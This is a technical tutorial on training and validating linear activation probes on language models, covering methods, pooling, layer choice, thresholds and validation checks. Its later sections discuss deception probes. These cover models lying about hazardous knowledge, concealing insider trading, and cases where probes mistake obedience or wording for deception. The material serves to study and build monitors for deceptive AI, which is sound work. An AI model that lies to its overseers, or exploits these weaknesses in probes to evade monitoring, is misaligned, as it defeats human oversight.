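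A second set of texts can sometimes break a misleading correlation in the first. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the text, so a probe fitted on them could have detected likely text instead of true text. In the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but contains a very likely pair of words. A probe that only detects likely text would fail on the two sets combined.

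Language models can write the examples, though simple prompts tend to produce words that give away the label. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o directly for conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences, but the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations first and write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles.

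GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They then fitted a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, and removed messages that it could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They also discarded ambiguous texts from their test sets, so their results give little evidence about borderline conversations.

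Hard negatives are examples that resemble the concept but lack it. For each concept, Wu and colleagues looked for related words with more than one meaning and had a language model write texts using the other meaning. For personal data, hard negatives could include the month of May, or an order number with as many digits as a phone number. Wu and colleagues used hard negatives only for testing, but adding some to the training set should reduce false alarms on similar texts.

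Existing datasets can have defects that are easy to miss. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In one dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This difference matters a great deal for a probe that reads only the last token.

Another dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A logistic regression probe classified some sentences labelled "grammatical" as ungrammatical, and it was right about most of them. Reading the texts where a probe disagrees with the labels is therefore an easy way to find labelling errors.

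### Saving activations and choosing tokens

Each text goes through the model once, in the format that the model will receive in use. Chat formats surround each message with tokens that mark who is speaking. These are better left out of the training data, because they are identical in both classes and dilute any average. They made up 53% of the tokens in Bajwa and Poesio's training texts on high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio left them out and used all the remaining tokens, because any part of a conversation can raise the stakes. For sycophancy, they used only the tokens in the model's reply.

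Marks and Tegmark found which token to probe by experiment. They ran Llama 2 13B on a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same statement about Toronto. They then measured how much each replacement moved the model towards answering "true". Apart from the city's name and the end of the prompt, the replacements that mattered were at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The model seems to collect information about the whole statement there. The full stop was the better place to read, because activations at the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

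Many people also standardise the activations before fitting, by subtracting each entry's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. These averages and standard deviations become part of the probe, because activations from new texts must be standardised with the same values.

### Computing the direction

In the formulas below, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each entry of the activation varies, and how the entries vary together, among examples of the same class.

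**Difference in means.**

w = μ₊ − μ₋

This method has no settings to tune and needs no search. It ignores Σ, so it can put large weights on entries that vary for reasons unrelated to the concept.

**Whitened difference in means.**

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

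**Logistic regression with an L2 penalty.** This method searches for the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ [−yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the first sum runs over the examples, yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the sigmoid of w·hᵢ + b. The first part is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. The second part, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. With normal distributions, equal covariances and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA, but it doesn't need to estimate Σ and doesn't assume that the data are normal.

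**First principal component.**

w = the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ (v·(hᵢ − μ₊))²

The sum includes only the positive examples, so w is the direction in which they vary most. This direction represents the concept only if the examples differ mainly in how strongly they show it.

**Linear artificial tomography (LAT).** In Wu and colleagues' version, one pairs up all the examples at random and takes the difference within each pair, scaled to length 1:

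δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

w is then the first principal component of these differences. About half the pairs contain one example of each class, so the concept contributes more to the variation than it does among positive examples alone. The scaling prevents a few very large differences from dominating. Neither LAT nor the first principal component determines which end of w is positive, so one still needs a few labels to find out.

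### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two entries. Negative examples average (0, 0) and positive examples average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9:

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The difference-in-means probe uses only the first entry. The class averages for that entry are 1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the classes are 1 standard deviation apart. With normal distributions, this gives an AUROC of 0.76.

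The second entry has the same average in both classes, but it predicts most of the noise in the first entry because the two rise and fall together. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry from the first removes this predictable noise and leaves a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44. The averages are still 1 apart, so the separation rises to 1/√0.19 = 2.29 and the AUROC to 0.95.

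The LDA formula gives the same answer:

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1/0.19) × (1, −0.9)

This is proportional to (1, −0.9). Its cosine similarity with the plain difference is 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees, so two probes for the same concept can point in quite different directions.

The first principal component of the positive examples is proportional to (1, 1), the direction of the shared noise. It separates the classes by only 0.51 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. LAT finds a direction close to this component.

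LDA's advantage depends on the noise staying the same. The table gives the separation when directions fitted at a correlation of 0.9 are applied to data with another correlation. The middle row's method, a compromise between the other two, adds 1 to each diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it.

| Direction | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
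| Compromise, (1, −0.45) | 1.60 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Whitened difference, (1, −0.9) | 2.29 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The whitened direction is better than the plain one only while the correlation stays above 0.45. Marks and Tegmark therefore use Σ⁻¹ only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Regularisation

In a real model, Σ has thousands of rows and columns, and people usually estimate it from fewer examples than that. The estimate then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker solve this by adding a constant λ to the diagonal:

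w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here, I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference in means, while a small λ corrects for nearly all of the estimated noise. λ is measured in units of τ, the average variance of an activation's entries within a class, because raw values of λ aren't comparable across models. τ was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B but between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. The compromise in the table above uses λ = τ.

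Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ, plus the plain difference in means, on these two models and Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted probes for two concepts, the truth of answers to TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) and positive sentiment in Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had λ close to τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain difference scored between 0.60 and 0.89 and did worst on Gemma, where it was not much better than guessing for either concept.

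Marks and Tegmark found difference in means about as accurate as logistic regression. Their datasets probably explain much of the discrepancy. Each dataset uses one template and covers one topic, so there is little unrelated variation to correct for, while TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews vary in many ways. For varied real-world text, difference in means is a useful baseline but a risky choice for the final probe. It is more useful as a direction for steering.

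Logistic regression also needs a penalty when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In that case, some direction almost always separates the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights grow indefinitely, and the direction of w approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Marks and Tegmark point out that this direction can tilt away from the concept's direction, which reduces interference from something else that varies in the data.

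There is no standard value for the penalty strength λ. Bajwa and Poesio use λ = 10 on standardised activations, following Apollo Research. Tyagi and Heimersheim use C = 1 in the scikit-learn library, where C is the inverse of λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten values for each dataset and keep the one with the best validation AUROC. Trying several values is the safest approach with enough data, because the right value depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples.

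### Pooling

The usual rules for pooling the token scores are:

- last token: w·h_T, where T is the number of tokens
- mean: (1/T) Σₜ w·hₜ
- maximum: maxₜ w·hₜ

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the last token because it can draw on the whole text through attention. A probe on that token misses the concept if the model has not carried it forward, as may happen with a name in the first line of a long message.

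Averaging over tokens suits concepts with evidence throughout the text, such as sentiment, but dilutes evidence confined to a short passage. If an address fills 12 of 2,000 tokens and raises the score of each by 5, the mean score rises by only 0.03, which ordinary variation between texts can easily hide.

The maximum keeps that address, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If the scores were independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 20 would average about 1.9 and the highest of 2,000 about 3.4. A threshold that suits short messages could therefore flag many harmless long ones.

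The evidence is mixed, as these weaknesses would suggest. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on high-stakes conversations, the last token did consistently poorly. The mean did nearly as well as the best rule, a weighted average with learned weights. The maximum came close to the best rule on a medical dataset, perhaps because specific words determine the stakes there. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum of learned features was better than the mean at detecting false statements in models' answers for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of about 0.015 to 0.021 in AUROC.

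In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the last token beat the maximum in all six cases, by up to 0.10. However, they fitted the direction only on last tokens and then applied it to every token, where the averages and noise can be different. Their result is a good reason to fit a probe on the same kind of tokens it will score, but it isn't evidence against the maximum in general.

Another operation, also called max pooling, takes the largest value of each activation entry over all tokens and then applies the probe to the resulting vector. Averaging the activations before applying the probe gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards, but the order matters when taking the maximum. The resulting vector may mix entries from many tokens and resemble no activation the model computed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method worked poorly. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from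 LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance topics, found that it worked best on the social and governance tasks. Using the last token worked best on the environmental task, which was the easiest.

For personal data, the maximum token score is the natural first choice. Comparing all the rules on validation texts takes almost no compute once every token's activations are saved. Very long conversations need more complex rules, such as the maximum over short windows of tokens in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

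### Choosing the layer

The standard way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at each candidate layer and compare the probes' AUROC on validation texts. With little data, one can instead use cross-validation, which splits the training texts into several parts and holds out each in turn. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B in this way. For Gemma 2 9B, Kantamneni and colleagues got the best results at layer 20 of 42. The final test should use texts that played no part in the choice, because the best validation score among 42 layers will be slightly too high.

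Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice matters by fitting probes at ten depths. The AUROC for truthfulness at five of these was:

| Share of the layers passed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 25% | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 44% | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 62.5% | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 87.5% | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

Very early layers were clearly worse. Beyond three eighths of the depth, the AUROC for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04. Someone who can't search over layers will therefore lose little by fitting the probe just before the middle.

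Middle layers do well because the early layers have not yet combined the words into a meaning, while the last ones prepare to predict the next token. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) supports the explanation about early layers. In Llama 3.1, probes could already read the language and tense of a text in early layers, but truth was most readable in the middle. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. It attributes this to intermediate layers keeping enough information while discarding low-level detail. Lee and colleagues cite similar results for hallucination, persuasion, refusal, sycophancy and other concepts, where layer 15 of 28 was best.

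The pattern has exceptions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance on general text tasks rose up to the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the final layers. The best layer was usually one of the last few, though not always the very last, so a search that stops at the first peak could miss it.

Where you read activations within a layer may matter more than which layer you choose. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports over 54,000 evaluations on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages and activations averaged over all tokens. Probing the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the final layer changed a model's average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points.

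Each layer also rescales the residual stream before its feedforward block, the part that processes each token separately. Probing this rescaled vector at 60% depth gained 2.0 to 3.5 points, with an average of 2.4. That is 86% of the gain from an exhaustive search over all layers and positions. Odonnat and colleagues picked this position after seeing the results on the same tasks, so the gain on a new task may be smaller. Trying it takes one extra line of code and no extra run of the model.

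### How many examples

A few hundred examples are usually enough to start with. Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept, half positive and half negative, and Bajwa and Poesio used about 300 to 1,500 per class. More complicated probes need more data. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling worked best on small datasets, and that rules that use weighted averages overtook it only with more data.

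Examples from the setting where the probe will run are more useful than synthetic ones. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by adding just 32 such examples, half of them positive, to their synthetic training data. The synthetic data was still useful when they had 256 real examples.

For rare behaviour, there may be thousands of negative examples and only a handful of positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the extra negatives help. They used two tasks:

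- To detect spam emails, they fitted probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with 1,750 negative examples.
- To detect dishonest answers, they fitted probes on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B with 340 negative examples.

The researchers varied the number of positive examples and compared probes fitted with extra negatives to probes fitted on equal numbers of each class. Each test set was half positive and half negative. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which shuffled the examples used for training and testing. The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags when it also flags 1% of the negatives.

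| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The variance of the estimated difference between class means suggests why the gain in AUROC is largest with few positives. If an activation entry has variance σ² within each class, the error in its estimated mean difference has variance σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. More negatives can't lower it further, because the five positives alone contribute 0.2σ². With 100 of each, the variance is already only 0.02σ², so extra negatives can reduce it very little.

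The gains did not carry over well to different data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. A large set of negatives from one source may teach the probe what is normal for that source only.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real examples. Across all 13 probe types, tripling the positives worked best. Increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the results worse, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar.

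In another test on Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though there were exceptions. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so subtler concepts may need many more examples.

When the classes differ in size, one normally weights the errors. Tyagi and Heimersheim used scikit-learn's "balanced" option, which multiplies each example's error by n/(2n_c), where n is the total number of examples and n_c is the number in that example's class. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as each negative. They found that this weighting worked better than sampling the two classes at different rates.

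Results with so few positives depend heavily on which ones are in the training set, so a single run is weak evidence. Fitting adds no randomness for difference in means and practically none for logistic regression, whose error has a single lowest point. Probes with learned pooling weights lack that single lowest point, so they can differ between runs on the same data. Bajwa and Poesio fit three such probes and average their scores.

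### Setting the threshold

A deployed probe needs a threshold. For LDA, the rule that makes the fewest errors has a formula, which appears in slightly different notation in *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011). It flags a text if

w·h ≥ ½ w·(μ₊ + μ₋) + log(π₋/π₊)

where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of positive and negative texts in use. If both are one half, the last term is zero and the threshold lies midway between the average scores of the two classes.

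In the two-dimensional example, w is (5.26, −4.74) before any rescaling, and the midpoint is 2.63. If only one text in a thousand is positive, the last term adds 6.91 and the threshold becomes 9.54. The probe would then make few errors because it flags almost nothing, but it would catch only about 3% of positive examples, whose scores average 5.26 with a standard deviation of 2.29.

This is rarely what anyone wants, because the rule treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, subtracting log 100, or 4.61, lowers the threshold to 4.93. The probe then catches 56% of the positives and wrongly flags 1.6% of the negatives. In 100,000 texts, it makes 56 correct detections and raises about 1,600 false alarms.

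Real activations don't follow normal distributions exactly, so in practice one scores a set of ordinary negative texts and picks the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them. Choosing the threshold this way takes more data than fitting the probe. With 1,000 negatives, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 negatives, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

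A threshold only applies to the probe and the kind of data it was chosen for. Bajwa and Poesio point out that logistic regression scores are centred on zero while difference-in-means scores are not, and that thresholds don't transfer to data from a new source. Class weighting also shifts the scores. After balanced weighting, a logistic regression probe gives probabilities as if half of all texts contained the concept, so for a rare concept, an output of 0.5 does not mean the text has a 50% chance of containing it.

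## How to check that a probe has found the concept

A high AUROC on held-out texts shows that a probe can separate the two classes in that dataset, but not which difference between them it uses. If every message with personal data in the dataset is a complaint and every other message is a product question, a probe that detects complaints will score perfectly.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either. With a rival, they are opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth on rival trials is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

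Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play this game. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial, with about twice as many training examples, scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score below chance can therefore come from ambiguous training labels, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped representing the truth. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe could recover a truth the model had to work out for itself.

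### Test on other sources and hard negatives

The most direct check is to apply the probe to texts from another source, such as a different product or a different group of annotators. An AUROC that falls towards 0.5 suggests that the probe relied on something missing from the new texts, while one well below 0.5 suggests that it relied on something whose correlation with the concept is reversed there.

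Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes could distinguish true Spanish translations from false ones, in a dataset where truth and the text's log probability had a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tended to be improbable, such as the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89.

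A low score can also mean that the new texts are harder or have different labels. To check, one can fit a second probe on part of the new data and test it on the rest. If the second probe does well, the concept is readable in the new texts and the original probe's direction caused the low score.

The original probe must stay fixed during the test, because refitting can change what it measures. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. When he refitted the probe on ally trials for each version, its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the version where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the fixed one scored 0.986, although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials.

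Hard negatives need a separate score because a few of them barely affect the overall one. Suppose a probe for phone numbers has an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary messages, which make up 90% of the negatives, and 0.60 on order numbers that look like phone numbers, which make up the other 10%. The combined AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.95, even though the probe can hardly tell order numbers from phone numbers.

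### Compare with a classifier that sees only the words

A probe should beat a classifier that has no access to activations. The simplest such classifier is a bag-of-words model. AXBENCH reports an average AUROC of 0.914 for bag-of-words and 0.940 for the linear probe. This means that, on average, bag-of-words ranked a negative example above a positive one in 8.6% of pairs, and the probe did so in 6.0%. The probe made only about 30% fewer of these errors.

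The way Wu and colleagues built the dataset may explain part of the bag-of-words score. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier could separate the two sets by differences in the models' vocabulary.

If the word classifier performs nearly as well as the probe, the test can't show whether the probe reads anything beyond the words. The word classifier may then be good enough as a detector, but finding out what the probe reads requires test examples whose words don't predict the label.

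*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which lies and honest answers have the same wording. It is built from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. In one of the collection's datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials are lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials.

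One study tested directions computed as the difference between a model's mean activations in deceptive roles and in honest ones. As a chance baseline, it also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. At the middle layer of Llama and Qwen, the study's three main directions scored within the range that covered 95% of the random ones. On Gemma they reached only the edge of that range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it. On most of the models, then, these directions mainly tracked the wording of a denial.

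The word classifier's input should also include the prompt, because the prompt also affects the activations on the reply. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. A text classifier could still tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

### Try random labels

A probe with many parameters may memorise its task instead of revealing something about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

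For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 categories. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
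| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe used the concept or something else. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

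For a probe that classifies whole texts, the random labels must belong to something that recurs in both the training and test sets. If each text gets its own random label, the AUROC on held-out texts will average 0.5 whatever the activations contain. If the messages come from 40 templates, each template can get a random label. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 for personal data and 0.93 for the random labels may be recognising templates, because the difference, its selectivity, is only 0.02. If it scored 0.60 on the random labels, its selectivity would be 0.35, and it would be much less likely to be relying on templates.

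*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to current models. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves only position to learn from. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

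Selectivity depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74% accuracy on the control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about the control task's random labels. Activations identify words, and each word determines its label, so the control task is easier when words are easier to read from the activations.

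Testing with random labels also can't identify every probe that has learned the wrong concept. A probe meant to detect personal data could have high selectivity even if it detects complaints instead, because it hasn't memorised anything.

### Compare with a model of random weights

Another baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does almost as well on this model's activations as on the trained model's, it may be using information that was already in the input.

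Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained representations of individual words but replaced the layers that combine words with untrained ones. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this model, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The probe on the second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the one on the partly untrained model, but its selectivity was 31.4 points against 20.6, so it relied less on recognising individual words.

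Training made a larger difference in finding the word that each word is grammatically attached to, a task that depends more on context. A simple probe reached 79.9% accuracy on the untrained model and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

If a probe also scores well on a model with random weights, the trained model may still have the concept, since even random layers pass on much of their input. For someone building a detector, the score mainly suggests that a text classifier that uses less compute might be enough.

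### Remove the direction

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. To test whether the model uses a direction, one can remove it from the activations while the model runs:

h ← h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1. If removing w changes the model's behaviour no more than removing a random direction does, there is no evidence that the model uses w. For personal data, one could ask the model to redact messages and count the names and addresses it misses before and after removing w.

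If removing a direction does not change the model's behavior, the model may not use the concept in this task, or it may read the concept from directions that remain. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best probe was (1, −0.9) and the difference in means was (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction still lets a new probe reach an AUROC of 0.63, but removing the difference in means instead lowers this to 0.5, because the two classes then have the same average. It is therefore better to remove the difference in means and then fit a new probe to confirm that the concept is no longer readable.

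Marks and Tegmark shifted Llama 2's activations along a probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true, or true statements as false. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident as it was about statements that really had the other truth value. They fitted the directions on statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 for making false statements seem true and 0.19 for the reverse. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and 0.90, even though both types of probe classified the translation statements about equally well.

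A direction can also affect behaviour without being a good detector. The difference in means from likely and unlikely text was poor at classifying truth in general, but it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

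This check matters more for steering than for detection, because steering requires a direction that affects the model's output. A detector can be useful even if the model doesn't use the detector's direction, provided that the detector works on realistic data.

### Hold out combinations of known concepts

A probe may recognise a concept only in the contexts where it appeared during training. Suppose the training messages contain names only in complaints and addresses only in product questions. In use, some product questions will also contain names, and the probe may miss them.

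Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied such cases with simulated activations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They created sets of 50 to 10,000 concepts, with only a few active at a time, and used a fixed matrix to compress them into a vector with fewer dimensions. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data and used those as the test data. In their simplest example, the training data includes the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A probe for the first concept can then use the third as evidence against it, which fails when the two appear together in the test data.

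Superposition makes this failure more likely, because the concepts' directions overlap and a linear probe picks up interference from other active concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The estimates leave out unknown constants and are for recovering all the concepts, so a probe for one concept may still work well.

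In the simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached about 83% accuracy on the new combinations. SAE latents offered no consistent advantage over the raw activations, and more training data didn't help. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches separately for the few dictionary directions that best reconstruct each activation. FISTA barely helped with the SAE's own dictionary, but with the true dictionary it reached about 97% accuracy at every size. The main problem was therefore that the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

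The paper proposes sparse coding, which alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, but with larger sets it learned poor dictionaries and did worse than the linear probe. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.8% over eight text classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. Those datasets didn't hold out any combinations, so we can't tell from them whether the advantage on new combinations carries over to real models. For now, the paper gives stronger reasons to test linear probes on new combinations than to replace them with sparse coding.

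The test is easy to set up when the labels cover more than one property. For the personal data detector, one could train on English names and Japanese addresses, plus negatives in both languages, and test on Japanese names and English addresses. The detector fails if it performs much worse on these than on the combinations seen in training.

### Predict the activations from the concepts

When two concepts usually occur together, one can also reverse the direction of prediction. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, introduced the encoding probe, which is a linear regression that predicts activations from labelled features of the text. They measure its error as the share of variance in the activations that it fails to explain:

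U = (squared prediction error) / (total squared variation around the mean)

They then leave out one feature, refit the regression and see how much U rises. The increase is what that feature contributes beyond all the others. Suppose U is 0.60 with labels for both personal data and complaints. If U rises to 0.65 without the complaint label but stays at 0.60 without the personal data label, the personal data label contributes nothing beyond its correlation with complaints. A probe for personal data could still score well by detecting complaints.

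Shen and colleagues used this method to check whether BERT, an older language model, represents grammar or only the words that correlate with it. Leaving out the grammatical features increased the error even when the regression included word features, so grammar contributed independently, though less than the word features did.

Comparing probe accuracies can be misleading. In experiments on wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did.

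The method can only separate concepts that someone has labelled, and features with more dimensions can seem more important. Like an ordinary probe, it measures association, not whether the model uses the concept. A concept can account for very little of the variance and still be easy to read, so a small contribution is no reason to reject a detector.

### A worked case: the deception probe

Apollo Research's deception probe shows why these checks matter. It was trained on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions for the same fact, and it initially scored AUROCs above 0.96 on realistic tests of deception, such as concealing insider trading.

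*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but the direction from the instruction pairs often separated them poorly.

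The probe also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In one test, the model had instructions to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about known software problems.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But a model that makes a true statement is obeying if it was told to be honest and disobeying if it was told to deceive. The probes could therefore have learned to detect disobedience, which would also explain the Boeing example.

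von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this and other explanations on eight earlier truth and deception probes. They first collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Since the prompt alone gave away which answers were false, they also placed both answers under the character's prompt.

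They then built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer uses them. For 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

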